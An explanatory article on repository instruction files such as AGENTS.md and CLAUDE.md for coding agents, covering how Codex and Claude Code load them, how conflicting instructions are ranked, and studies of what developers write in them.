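# Repository instruction files and persistent project memory as written background norms for coding agents

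## What instruction files are and why coding agents need them

An instruction file is a text file that software developers keep with a project's code to give a coding agent standing guidance. It includes the commands that build and test the project, the team's conventions, and a list of what the agent should leave alone. The two most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The ending ".md" marks a file in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists in plain text. Developers normally store the file in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its change history, so that the whole team and its agents work from the same rules. Researchers also use names such as context file, manifest and rule file.

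### Agents, sessions and context

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and finish a programming task by itself. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a developer asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The output of each step is added to the text the model uses to choose the next step.

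The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the commands the model writes, and asks the developer for permission where the settings require it. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and OpenAI's Codex are also harnesses.

A model's context is the input it has when it produces its next output. In Claude Code, this consists of the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands, the harness's own instructions and the project's instruction file. When the context nears its size limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit details that the developer typed early on. The harness then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so the rules in that file stay in context even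 if the summary omits rules given in the chat.

A session is one continuous run of an agent, and each new session begins without the conversation history of earlier ones. A developer can reopen an old session, because Claude Code stores the transcript on disk, but the model retains only what a person or program has saved outside it. If a developer explained on Monday that the tests need a database, a new session on Tuesday starts without that explanation. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction files in public repositories, gives sparing developers from explaining the same rules in each session as a reason to keep such a file. Anthropic similarly advises developers to add a line to the file when the agent makes a mistake for the second time, when a reviewer catches something the agent should have known about the code, when they type a correction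 they also typed last session, or when a new colleague would need the same information.

Steve Kearns of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the AGENTS.md format, notes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (2026) that an agent can usually work out a project's programming language, naming conventions and test locations from the code, but cannot reliably infer that the obvious command is the wrong one. His example is Kubo, a program written in Go. Anyone who knows Go would build it with `go build`, but the project's own `make build` supplies settings that the program requires, and its AGENTS.md tells agents to use that command. Agents therefore need instruction files both because they lack memory and because some of the information they need is missing from the code. A model that reads code better removes only part of the second reason.

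### An example file and a four-word request

The following file is invented. It belongs to the booking website of a public library.

```
# AGENTS.md

- Start the site with `make dev`.
- Run the tests with `make test`, not `pytest`. They need a database.
- The login code is in `accounts/`. The folder `old_login/` is dead code.
- Record errors with `log_event()`, not `print()`.
- Never write a card number or a password to a log.
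- Do not change the `readers` table. Another team owns it.
- Do not push to `main`. Open a pull request.
- Every bug fix needs a test that fails without the fix.
- A task is finished when `make test` and `make lint` both pass.
```

`make test` is a command. The line on `log_event()` is a convention, because the program would run just as well with `print()` but the team has settled on `log_event()`. The lines on the `readers` table and on `main`, the official version of the code, are prohibitions. The line requiring a test with every bug fix is an expectation about quality.

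A developer now opens a new session and types "fix the login bug". Readers whose card number begins with a zero cannot log in because the database stores card numbers as whole numbers, which drops the zero. The agent can discover this from the code, but the code may not show how the team wants it fixed.

A search for "login" turns up two folders, and the agent can tell from the line on `accounts/` which one is in use. The usual test command, `pytest`, fails because it has no database, and an agent without the second line of the list might spend a long time trying to fix a bug that doesn't exist. While looking for the real bug, the agent may well print each card number as it arrives. Two lines of the file apply here, one on how to log and one on what to keep out of the log. The most natural fix is to change the card-number column in the `readers` table from a number to text. This is against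 the file's rules, so the agent has to pad the number back to its full length in `accounts/` instead. It then adds a test with a card number that begins with zero, confirms that the test fails on the old code, runs `make test` and `make lint`, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that a colleague reviews before the change joins the main version.

The developer reasonably left all of this out of the request, since a colleague would have known it. A colleague would also know things that appear in neither text. For example, the team might avoid changing the login page in the week when schools register new readers. Or the other team might plan to convert the column next month, which would make the padding wasted work and a message to them the better fix. Tacit understanding is what competent members of a team know and expect of one another without having stated it. An instruction file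 can replace it only to the extent that somebody has written it down, and only if the agent acts on what it reads.

### Background norms, and what they are not

Most of the lines in the library's file are background norms, meaning expectations that apply to every task in the project unless the developer asks for something else. The task prompt, here the four words about the login bug, is a request for one piece of work and stops applying when that work ends. The norms carry over to the next request, which may concern the calendar or the opening hours, without anyone having to repeat them. But if the site is down and the developer types "skip the test, just get people logged in", that request overrides the line on tests. The AGENTS.md website gives the same rule, that an explicit prompt overrides the file.

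A README, a repository's introductory document, is written for people. The maintainers of the AGENTS.md website say the README is for quick starts, project descriptions and contribution guidelines, while the agent's file is for build steps, tests and conventions that might clutter the README. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, by a member of the Cooperative Computing Lab, a research group at the University of Notre Dame, describes the two files as doing the same kind of job for different readers. The division is partly for convenience, since an agent can also read the README. But the agent may not open the README, whereas the harness automatically loads the instruction file into the context. Every line therefore takes up space in every session, including the many where it is irrelevant, so Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md.

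An enforced check works outside the model. It may be an automated test, a linter (a program that flags style violations), a permission setting that blocks a command, or a hook (a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every edit). Anthropic's *Best practices* calls CLAUDE.md instructions "advisory" and hooks "deterministic". The harness runs a hook regardless of what the model produces, but it passes an instruction file to the model as text, which the model may not follow.

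The same rule can be both written in an instruction file and enforced by a tool. The library's maintainers could configure the linter to reject `print()` and the code host to refuse direct pushes to `main`. The corresponding lines in the file would then only save the agent a failed attempt. Kearns recommends this kind of enforcement wherever a tool can do the job reliably, and warns against leaving the file as the only thing that prevents an invalid change. Other rules are harder to enforce this way. Without a good deal of extra work, an ordinary linter can't tell whether a test would have failed before the fix, or whether a string of digits in a log is somebody's card number. Instruction files matter most for expectations like these, where no automatic check would catch a violation.

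### From editor rules to a shared format

The first of these files were for editors in which a person watched each suggestion. Cursor introduced `.cursorrules`, a file at the top of the repository for "repo-level rules", in version 0.32, according to its *Changelog*. The entry is undated but describes a model released on 9 April 2024 as a couple of days old, so it dates from that month. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Experiments Boost AI Copilot Functionality* (2024) reported that the August 2024 update to Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code added an experimental setting for instructions to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Visual Studio Code's *October 2024 (version 1.95)* (2024) release notes showed developers how to keep such instructions in the editor's settings or in a separate file; the sample file requires private fields to begin with an underscore. In January 2025 GitHub (2025)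 extended the file `.github/copilot-instructions.md` to the chat on its website, so one file in the repository applied to the website and two editors.

Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, which an early Anthropic guide describes as a special file that Claude automatically pulls into context. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 (AI Agent Index). OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* already stated that developers could guide the agent with AGENTS.md files. OpenAI (2025) later explained that it needed a predictable place for Codex to find coding conventions, build steps and testing requirements. In August 2025, it released AGENTS.md as an open format for any agent. The format specifies a file name and ordinary Markdown, with no required fields.

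By then, a team using three different tools might have been keeping three copies of the same rules. OpenAI said it handed AGENTS.md over to a neutral body because of this kind of fragmentation. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), with AGENTS.md as one of three founding contributions. The other two were the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data, and goose, an agent from the payments company Block.

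Anthropic co-founded the new body but was slower to adopt the format. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* told developers who already had an AGENTS.md file to create a CLAUDE.md that imports it. Newer versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md directly when a project has no CLAUDE.md.

### How many projects keep one

The fullest count is in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (2026) by Reshabh Sharma, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Sharma searched the public repositories on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, excluding archived projects and forks (copies of another repository). On 27 November 2026 the search returned about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files. The same search for CLAUDE.md returned about 1.1 million.

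These are counts of files, and a large project may have one for each of its parts; OpenAI's main repository once held 88. Sharma therefore ran a second search for files only at the root, the top level of a repository, where there can be at most one of each name. It found 719,000 AGENTS.md files, so about half of the 1.4 million total are in subfolders. Slightly more repositories have a CLAUDE.md at the root than an AGENTS.md, even though there are more AGENTS.md files in total. An older figure may also count files rather than projects. In December 2025, OpenAI and the foundation announced that more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md, but on the format's website the same number links to a search for files.

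Sharma took the starting point of his growth curve from archived copies of that website, which gave the count as "over 20k" in August 2025. By November 2026 the count had risen about 70-fold, or by roughly a third per month on average. The multiple is approximate because the starting figure is rounded and stayed unchanged on the site until at least early December 2025. Growth also seems to have slowed, since the number of AGENTS.md files rose by 46% between September and November 2026, or about a fifth per month. Sharma connects the growth with the length of the tasks that developers now hand over. Developers who no longer review each step cannot correct the agent along the way, so they have to write their corrections in advance.

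Totals for all of GitHub include many small personal projects, so Sharma also examined the 100 repositories with the most stars, the site's measure of popularity. Of these, 52 had an instruction file in November 2026, up from 47 two months before. Visual Studio Code's repository was the first to add one, a Copilot file in November 2024. By the end of 2025, 21 of the 52 had one, and the other 31 added theirs during 2026. AGENTS.md was the most common format, found in 46 of the 52, followed by CLAUDE.md in 23 and Copilot's file in 11. Many projects had more than one. The Linux kernel added its file in autumn 2026. At the end of September 2026, the developers of OpenAI's Codex deleted the AGENTS.md at the root of their repository, along with all their other local guidance for agents.

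## How AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md reach the model, and which instruction wins

Sharma reports the deletion in the Codex repository but gives no reason for it, and no public explanation is known. *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md*, a May 2026 blog post, describes the file as a set of directions without reasons, covering Rust, testing, the terminal interface and safety boundaries. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their AGENTS.md to avoid "bloated context", but no known evidence connects that advice to the deletion.

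Deleting one project's instruction file doesn't change how Codex handles other projects' files. Codex and Claude Code can each load several files for one session. When those files conflict, the harness resolves a few cases by leaving a file out, and the model has to resolve the rest.

### What Codex loads

Suppose the developers of the library's booking website add a folder called `prototypes/` for experiments. They give it its own AGENTS.md, which exempts the folder from the rule on tests.

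According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first looks in `~/.codex`, a folder in the developer's home directory that holds personal preferences for every project. It then finds the root of the repository, which by default is the folder that contains `.git`. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to choose a different marker. From the root, Codex walks down to the working directory, where the developer started the session, and takes at most one instruction file from each folder on the way.

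If a developer starts Codex at the top of the library's repository, Codex therefore loads the personal file and the root AGENTS.md. It does not load the file in `prototypes/`, because that file is below the working directory. If the developer starts Codex inside `prototypes/`, it loads all three files, from the most general to the most specific.

In each folder, Codex looks for AGENTS.override.md before AGENTS.md, and ignores AGENTS.md if it finds the override. OpenAI's example is an override for a payments service, which gives the service its own test command and bans changing access keys without notifying the security channel. Developers can also list other file names, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md, for Codex to accept when a folder has neither file.

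Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 32,000 characters of English, unless the developer raises the limit. Because it adds the root file first, a long root file can leave no room for the subfolder files closest to the work. Codex assembles the text once, at the start of a session, and OpenAI tells developers to restart the program if the instructions look out of date.

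### What Claude Code loads

Claude Code searches for CLAUDE.md files upward from the working directory, past the root of the repository, so a CLAUDE.md in a folder that holds several repositories applies to all of them. An organisation can install a central file on its developers' machines. This file loads first, followed by the developer's personal file and then the project's files. A developer can also keep private notes on a project in CLAUDE.local.md, which Claude Code places directly after the CLAUDE.md in the same folder. Claude Code joins all these files rather than replacing one with another.

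Unlike Codex, Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders of the working directory, each one when the agent first reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder. In the library's repository, the agent would get the exemption for prototypes when it first opens a prototype, wherever the developer started the session. By then it may already have planned the change, including a test it doesn't need.

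A CLAUDE.md file can import other files. The line `@docs/testing.md`, for example, makes Claude Code insert the text of that file, which may import further files, up to four steps deep. Imports keep a long file tidy but save no space in the context, because the imported text loads along with the rest. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, because another contributor may have written the import, and anyone who can edit an instruction file can instruct the agent.

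At launch, Claude Code loads the whole of each CLAUDE.md it finds, skipping any file larger than 4 MiB. Files that load later have a lower limit, which depends on the size of the model's context. The limit is 40,000 characters for a context of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and 150,000 or more for a context of a million. If one of these files exceeds the limit, the model receives the beginning and a note to read the rest, so the later rules are missing from its context until it does.

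### When Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

On 18 September 2026, a Claude Code engineer announced on X that version 2.1.277 would use AGENTS.md in a folder without a CLAUDE.md (reproduced in Sarajčić, 2026, *I don't want AGENTS.md*). Anthropic's documentation confirms the change but gives a stricter condition. By default, Claude Code does not load AGENTS.md at startup if there is a CLAUDE.md in the working directory or any folder above it. A CLAUDE.local.md also prevents AGENTS.md from loading, but the developer's personal file in `~/.claude` does not. A developer who adds private notes in a CLAUDE.local.md to a project that has only an AGENTS.md therefore loses the team's shared rules, unless they change a setting so that Claude Code reads both.

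Claude Code also ignores AGENTS.override.md. In the payments folder from OpenAI's example, which contains both an AGENTS.md and an override, Codex would follow the override instead of the AGENTS.md, while Claude Code would follow the AGENTS.md. Two developers on the same team could then have agents following different rules in the same folder, even though the team had adopted a shared format. Cursor differs again because it reads CLAUDE.md files the same way it reads AGENTS.md.

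Sarajčić objects to sharing an instruction file between agents, whatever the file is called. He has an interest in this argument because he writes for Kogen, a product that gives each agent a separate role. He argues that an agent reviewing code should be independent of the agent that wrote it, and that giving both the same instructions makes the reviewer adopt the builder's assumptions. This is somewhat persuasive for a file full of design advice, but much less so for a line such as "run the tests with `make test`", which both agents can use.

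### Rules for matching files, and skills

Both Cursor and Claude Code let developers split their instructions so that only the relevant part loads. Cursor's *Rules* describes small files in the folder `.cursor/rules`, each with a header that determines when it applies:

- A rule marked "always apply" loads in every chat session.
- A rule with a file pattern, such as `src/**/*.tsx`, loads when a matching file is in the context.
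- A rule with only a description loads when the agent judges it relevant.
- A rule with none of these loads only when the developer mentions it by name.

Claude Code has a similar folder, `.claude/rules`, in which a rule can list the paths it covers. The library's developers could restrict the ban on logging card numbers to `accounts/`, and an agent working on the calendar would never see it. But that agent could then write a log line containing a card number outside `accounts/` without having seen the ban. Path-specific rules therefore suit conventions about a kind of code better than prohibitions that apply everywhere.

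Tying rules to files doesn't resolve Sarajčić's objection, because a builder and a reviewer open the same files. *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns* (2026), another blog post, describes a proposed Codex option that would load a separate file for each role, such as AGENTS.refactor.md for restructuring code. The option had not shipped by March 2026.

A skill is a set of instructions for a recurring job, such as publishing a release. Anthropic recommends moving multi-step procedures from CLAUDE.md into skills, which load when the developer calls for them or when the model decides that they fit the request. Codex also shows the agent a short description of each skill and lets it choose one itself, according to OpenAI's *Customization*. A badly written description can keep good instructions out of the context, because the model may not recognise that the job calls for the skill. Rules tied to a file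 pattern don't depend on the model's judgement, since the harness loads them whenever a file name matches.

### Position in the context, and what a summary removes

Every message in Codex's input has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the roles in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex describes its file and network permissions in a developer message. The text of AGENTS.md comes next, followed by the user's request, both in the user role. OpenAI's instructions and the permissions therefore rank above AGENTS.md, but the roles don't determine whether AGENTS.md or the request takes priority.

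OpenAI's descriptions differ on how the files reach the model. In the *Codex Prompting Guide*, each file becomes a separate message with a heading that names its folder, whereas Bolin describes one message that combines several sources. The heading would help the model connect a rule with the part of the repository it covers. The guide also states that OpenAI trained the model to follow these instructions closely, so Codex does not rely on position alone.

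Claude Code likewise sends CLAUDE.md as a user message, directly after the system prompt, which contains the harness's opening instructions to the model. Some of the harness's instructions can conflict with the project's. For example, Claude Code has built-in instructions on commits and pull requests, and Anthropic suggests turning them off if CLAUDE.md has rules on the same subjects. Developers who want their text to carry more weight can add it to the system prompt when they launch Claude Code, or use a Codex setting that puts it in a developer message.

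Position matters again when the harness summarises a long session. Claude Code rereads the root CLAUDE.md at once, but it reloads files in subfolders and rules tied to file patterns only when the agent next opens a matching file. After a summary, an agent in the library's repository could therefore have the rule on tests but not the exemption for prototypes. Codex replaces its input with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Bolin does not specify whether Codex then inserts AGENTS.md again. Developers cannot read the encrypted item, so they cannot check whether it preserved a particular rule.

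### Which precedence rules the harness applies

According to the AGENTS.md website, the AGENTS.md file closest to the edited file takes precedence. OpenAI and Cursor rank nested files the same way. Cursor also ranks team rules above project rules, and project rules above the individual developer's. Anthropic orders the files from general to specific, but warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" if two of them conflict, and that personal and project rules don't override each other.

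When two instructions conflict, both usually remain in the context, because no program removes either one. A harness can compare file names and folders, but it cannot easily detect that "every change needs a test" contradicts "code in this folder needs no tests", because both are ordinary prose and the format has no fields for declaring a conflict.

| Rule | Published by | Applied by |
|---|---|---|
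| AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it | OpenAI | Harness |
| CLAUDE.md in or above the working directory replaces AGENTS.md | Anthropic | Harness, by default |
| The file closest to the edited file wins | AGENTS.md website, OpenAI, Cursor | Model |
| Team rules beat project rules, which beat personal rules | Cursor | Model, since Cursor merges them all |
| The developer's request beats any file | AGENTS.md website | Model |

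When the model has to apply the precedence rules itself, the harness can at least include the ranking in the prompt. OpenAI did this in a change to Codex titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*. The added text says that deeper files take precedence over shallower ones and that direct instructions take precedence over both. It also tells the model to check for instruction files below the working directory, which would make up for the harness not loading them. But the full starter prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* contains no such lines, and according to the Codex documentation page AGENTS.md, an optional setting adds guidance on scope and precedence. Whether the model is given the ranking therefore seems to depend on the version and the settings.

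### A quick fix without a test

Suppose the library's root file now requires a test with every change, but the file in `prototypes/` exempts that folder. A developer starts an agent at the top of the repository and types "quick fix for the date picker in `prototypes/`, no tests please". The request and the nearest file both outrank the root file, so the agent should leave the test out. It should do the same even if the harness never loads the exemption, because the request alone outranks the root file.

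If the developer leaves out "no tests please", the outcome depends on which instruction files are loaded, since "quick" is hardly an explicit waiver. Codex has only the root rule in its context and will probably write a test, unless the model looks for a file in `prototypes/` unprompted. If the developer had started Codex in that folder, the exemption would have loaded after the root rule and taken precedence. Claude Code loads the exemption when the agent opens the date picker, but Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow it over the root rule. The developers could avoid the conflict by changing the root rule to "every change outside `prototypes/` needs a test", and the agent would then not need the second file.

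Now suppose that the date picker fails because of a function in a shared folder that the live website also uses. The nearest instruction file to that function is the root AGENTS.md, which requires a test. The developer asked for no test, and according to the AGENTS.md website, an explicit request overrides everything else. Taken literally, that ranking lets the agent change live code without a test. But the developer may have waived the test only because they expected the change to stay inside a prototype, and the ranking doesn't settle how far they meant the request to apply. A colleague who found the shared function would probably mention it before going further.

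"No tests" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent need not write a new test, or that it need not run the existing ones. Under the root file, a task is finished only when `make test` and `make lint` both pass, and the request does not clearly override that rule. If the agent skips the new test but still runs the existing ones, the developer loses a few minutes at most, and the tests may catch a fault in the booking pages that use the same function.

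## What developers write in these files: studies of public repositories

Real instruction files are usually longer and less selective than the library's invented AGENTS.md, in which nearly every line mattered for the login bug. In *Agent READMEs*, the main study of their content, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. They started from AIDev, a dataset of repositories to which coding agents have contributed, and kept the 8,370 with at least five stars to exclude toy projects. They then searched for three file names and found 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 instruction files for GitHub Copilot. Fewer than one in four of the repositories had any of the three, even though agents had worked on all of them.

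### Length, readability and change

The median CLAUDE.md has 485 words, the median Copilot file 535 and the median AGENTS.md 336. Most files have one title and six or seven main sections, but they vary widely. One web framework's AGENTS.md has 20 lines, while the CLAUDE.md of a project that builds tools for agents has 329 lines under 74 headings.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text. The median CLAUDE.md scored 16.6 in the first version of the paper, in the same band as technical reports, and 42.4 in the revised version, which is one band easier but still "difficult". I wouldn't rely much on either number, and the team warns in the revised version that a list of short commands scores as easy and a paragraph full of framework names scores as hard,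 regardless of how easy developers find them to read.

The findings on how the files change are more reliable. About 67% of the CLAUDE.md files had more than one commit (a saved change), as did about 60% of the other two kinds. Developers tended to commit in bursts, with a median gap between commits of about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and three days for Copilot's file. A typical change to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every kind of file, so the files grow. This growth is consistent with developers following Anthropic's advice to add a line when the agent repeats a mistake, but the study did not trace what prompted each change.

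### What the files cover

To find out what the files contain, the researchers sampled 332 of them. They collected the section headings, had three language models suggest labels for them, and merged the suggestions into 16 categories. Two people then independently labelled each file with every category that applied. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person helped settle the rest.

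Most of the same team had already done a smaller study of this kind. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests*, Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues (2025) labelled 253 CLAUDE.md files created between February and June 2025, from projects that had made at least 20 commits since adding the file. The table gives the share of files in each study that mention each subject, for 11 of the 16 categories.

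| Subject | Earlier study, 253 files | *Agent READMEs*, 332 files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 60.5% | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as rules for commits | 37.2% | 65.1% |
| Build and run commands | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| System overview | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Maintenance | 19.8% | 44.6% |
| The agent's role and behaviour | 15.4% | 24.1% |
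| Security | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Performance | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.3% | 8.7% |

The *Agent READMEs* figures used here come from the revised version and match the paper's published label counts (49 of 332 files for security, for example). The first version, from November 2025, gave slightly different shares of 69.9% for implementation details, 67.7% for architecture, 62.3% for build and run commands, and 14.5% each for security and performance. It also called build and run the most common category, as in the earlier study, but its table put testing first at 75%.

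The second column shows much higher figures for process and maintenance, but the samples are too different to establish a trend since early 2025. The second sample covers three tools instead of one and comes from a different selection of projects. Its labellers also assigned about 6.7 labels per file on first reading, compared with 4.9 in the earlier study, either because the files cover more topics or because the labellers applied labels more freely.

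A label also records only that a file mentions a subject, so the library's single line about card numbers would count as much as the security section of Hypha's CLAUDE.md, which explains three levels of access to the project's services.

### Conventions, prohibitions, quality and conduct

The 16 categories sort instructions by subject, so one category, such as testing, can include quite different kinds of demand. The testing section in the AGENTS.md of a project called Compass lists the test commands and how long each one takes. It forbids one technique ("Do NOT use `data-` attributes or CSS selectors to locate elements") and sets a standard for quality ("Write tests the way a user would use the application"). It also has a rule for how the agent should behave while the tests run ("NEVER CANCEL"), presumably because agents had been stopping slow commands early.

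Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, quote instructions of the same four kinds from the rule files that developers write for Cursor:

- Convention: "Use WordPress' '@wordpress/element' instead of direct React import."
- Prohibition: "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful"
- Quality expectation: "Cache expensive operations."
- The agent's own conduct: "Always ask clarifying questions when you don't have full context"

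The first two are specific enough for a simple program to detect a breach. The third leaves the agent to decide which operations are expensive and whether the extra complexity is worth it. The fourth is harder still because the agent has to notice that it is missing something. The study of real commits discussed later addresses how many instructions in real files are explicit enough to check.

Researchers can look for an effect when a convention is exact. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found two projects that added a four-space indentation rule after agents had started contributing. In the project that used Claude Code, 61% of the relevant lines in the agent's commits broke the rule before the developers wrote it down, and 11% did afterwards. In the project that used Copilot, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Data from two projects can't rule out other causes, such as a newer model. Claude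 Code also still wrote 939 wrongly indented lines after the change, which an automatic formatter would have corrected.

### Security, counted by file and by line

Labels for whole files can't show how much space a subject takes up. Jiang and Nam labelled single lines instead, in the Cursor rules of 401 repositories. The two authors coded 30 repositories by hand and then had a Gemini model label all the rest three times, keeping the majority verdict. On the 30 repositories, the model agreed with each author almost as well as they agreed with each other. They grouped the lines into five themes:

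| Theme | Repositories | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines: good practice in general, including testing, performance and security | 89% | 33% |
| Project: what the software does, its parts, tools and commands | 85% | 35% |
| Conventions: style, preferred libraries, where files go | 84% | 15% |
| Directives to the model: behaviour, workflow, persona, output | 50% | 8% |
| Examples | 50% | 9% |

The share for examples is a minimum, because the authors removed blocks of code before counting.

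Setup details and commands appear in 72% of the repositories but make up only 7% of the lines, while descriptions of the architecture and of what each component does make up 26%. Most of the project theme is therefore an overview of code that the agent can read for itself. The next section covers experiments that test whether such overviews help.

Security appears in 34% of these repositories, more than twice the share in *Agent READMEs*, but accounts for only 2% of the lines. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the average repository in the Cursor study has nearly five rule files, and a single line about security in any of them is enough to count. The human labellers in *Agent READMEs* probably applied a stricter standard. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 repeat the labelling, it found all but one of the 49 files that the humans had marked for security,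 but the humans had marked only 60% of the files it found. GPT-5 therefore marked about 80 files, or 24% of the sample. Some of the extra 30 or so are surely mistakes by the model, and others may be passing mentions that the humans chose not to count. I think roughly a quarter to a third of projects mention security somewhere, and few of them give it more than a line or two.

Developers write a lot about good code in general, but much less about particular properties that the finished software must have, such as keeping data private or responding quickly. Testing is the most common subject in *Agent READMEs*, and in the Cursor rules, instructions on testing, error handling and logging appear in 68% of repositories. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) coded 65 Cursor files by hand, most of them in the older `.cursorrules`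 format. Code quality and engineering practice made up 30.4% of the passages they coded, project structure and configuration 18.3%, and security 4.2%.

Some of what developers write, about security and other subjects, is no use to an agent. One instruction that Sun and colleagues quote reads, in full, "Security best practices are followed". Another file documents "banana" as the default secret key for signing login tokens. A third gives one capitalization style for component names and later a different one, using the same component as the example both times.

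### Rules without reasons

None of these studies counts how often developers give a reason for a rule. Most of the instructions they quote include no reason, which suggests that reasons are uncommon. However, researchers choose quotations to illustrate a category and may well trim them.

The exceptions, which include a reason, help an agent judge when an instruction applies. Compass's developers warn that the full test suite fails in restricted environments because it has to download a database program, and they recommend running the smaller suites instead. An agent with open network access can infer that the full suite should run. If the developers had written only "do not run the full suite", the agent could not tell when the ban stops making sense. The prohibition on `test-teardown` also comes with a reason, that the developer will run the command by hand or ask for it, so the agent can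 tell that the command is safe to run on request.

The library's file works the same way. The agent can follow "Do not change the `readers` table" without a reason, but from "another team owns it" it also learns whom to ask when the table is the source of the bug.

### Are the missing rules obvious, or hard to write?

Perhaps developers leave out security and the reasons for their instructions because they think these are obvious. A senior programmer doesn't need to be told to keep passwords out of the logs. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that agents may lack this background, and that developers may handle security elsewhere, through code review or automatic scanners. If they do, the absence of security rules in a file is weak evidence that the team doesn't care about security.

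But many developers include advice in these files even when it is obvious. Jiang and Nam found high-level programming advice, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", in 65% of repositories and describe it as what "any experienced developer already knows".

A weaker version of the explanation fits the evidence better. Developers may leave out what they expect the agent to get right. TypeScript is closely related to JavaScript, but its code states what type of data each function accepts, which an agent might have to guess in JavaScript. The JavaScript repositories in the Cursor study average 92 lines of guidelines, and the TypeScript ones average 50. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but there were only 17 JavaScript repositories, and a few very long files could produce the gap.

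The other explanation is that these expectations are hard to put into words. Many quality rules are vague, which supports this explanation. One of the files that Sun and colleagues read contains the rule "DO NOT write complicated and confusing code", which addresses a real concern but gives the agent almost nothing to act on. Presumably the developer who wrote it could recognise confusing code but couldn't say what makes it confusing. GPT-5's labelling is further, weak evidence, because it matched the human labels closely on testing and architecture but much less well on maintenance, where the wording is less distinctive.

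For security, though, difficulty explains little. "Use Laravel's prepared statements to prevent SQL injection" is a real instruction that is specific, gives a reason, and is no longer than most build commands. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues suggest similar instructions for any project, such as a ban on committing secrets, and anyone who knows the risk could write these in a minute.

I suspect developers write less about security than about commands and conventions partly because an agent's security mistakes are harder to notice. If the agent runs the wrong test command, the command fails and the developer adds a line to the file. But a query that an attacker could exploit may pass all the tests, so nothing prompts the developer to add an instruction. Files that grow by small corrections would then fill up with commands and conventions, whether or not security is obvious or hard to describe.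 None of the studies asked developers why they wrote what they did, so this explanation and the other two are guesses.

### Copied and generated files

Developers often add lines to these files without thinking about each one, contrary to what all of these explanations assume. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of the lines in their sample were exact duplicates. Some came from the documentation of a library that the project uses, others from public collections of templates. Directives to the model had the highest proportion of duplicates, so much of the apparent advice on how an agent should behave is text that developers copied from project to project. Sun and colleagues found that 61% of the commits that added a `.cursorrules` file touched more than ten files in total, which looks more like setting up a project from a template than writing down what a team has learnt.

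Agents can also write the first draft. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces the prompt that one agent uses to generate its own instruction file, OPENDEV.md. Under this prompt, a helper agent reads the configuration files, the README and two or three core source files, then reports the project's commands, main folders, architecture, code style and testing requirements. These topics resemble those at the top of the table in *Agent READMEs*. The list omits security and the reasons for rules. An agent that reads only code and configuration often could not find those reasons.

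It isn't clear how many public files began as generated drafts. Jiang and Nam found leftover chat in a small proportion of them, such as a line that begins "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", but a file no longer shows this evidence once a developer deletes the line. If generated drafts are common, commands and architecture are popular topics partly because a model can extract them from a repository, and their popularity is weaker evidence of what developers consider important.

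### Public repositories and the rest

The samples differ widely, even among public projects. The repositories in *Agent READMEs* have a median of 51 to 96 stars, depending on the tool. Those in Jiang and Nam's study average about 7,000 stars, and organisations own nearly three-quarters of them. Sun and colleagues set no minimum when they gathered 12,110 `.cursorrules` files, and 68.5% of the repositories they found have a single contributor. Developers working alone have no collaborators to agree norms with and little reason to revise them, which probably explains why two-thirds of these files never changed after the first commit, while most of those in *Agent READMEs* did.

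Two later studies sampled different kinds of repositories. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) again takes its 1,000 repositories from AIDev, so it also focuses on projects where agents already contribute, and it reuses the 16 categories. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) covers popular, active repositories whether or not agents work on them, and analyses individual statements.

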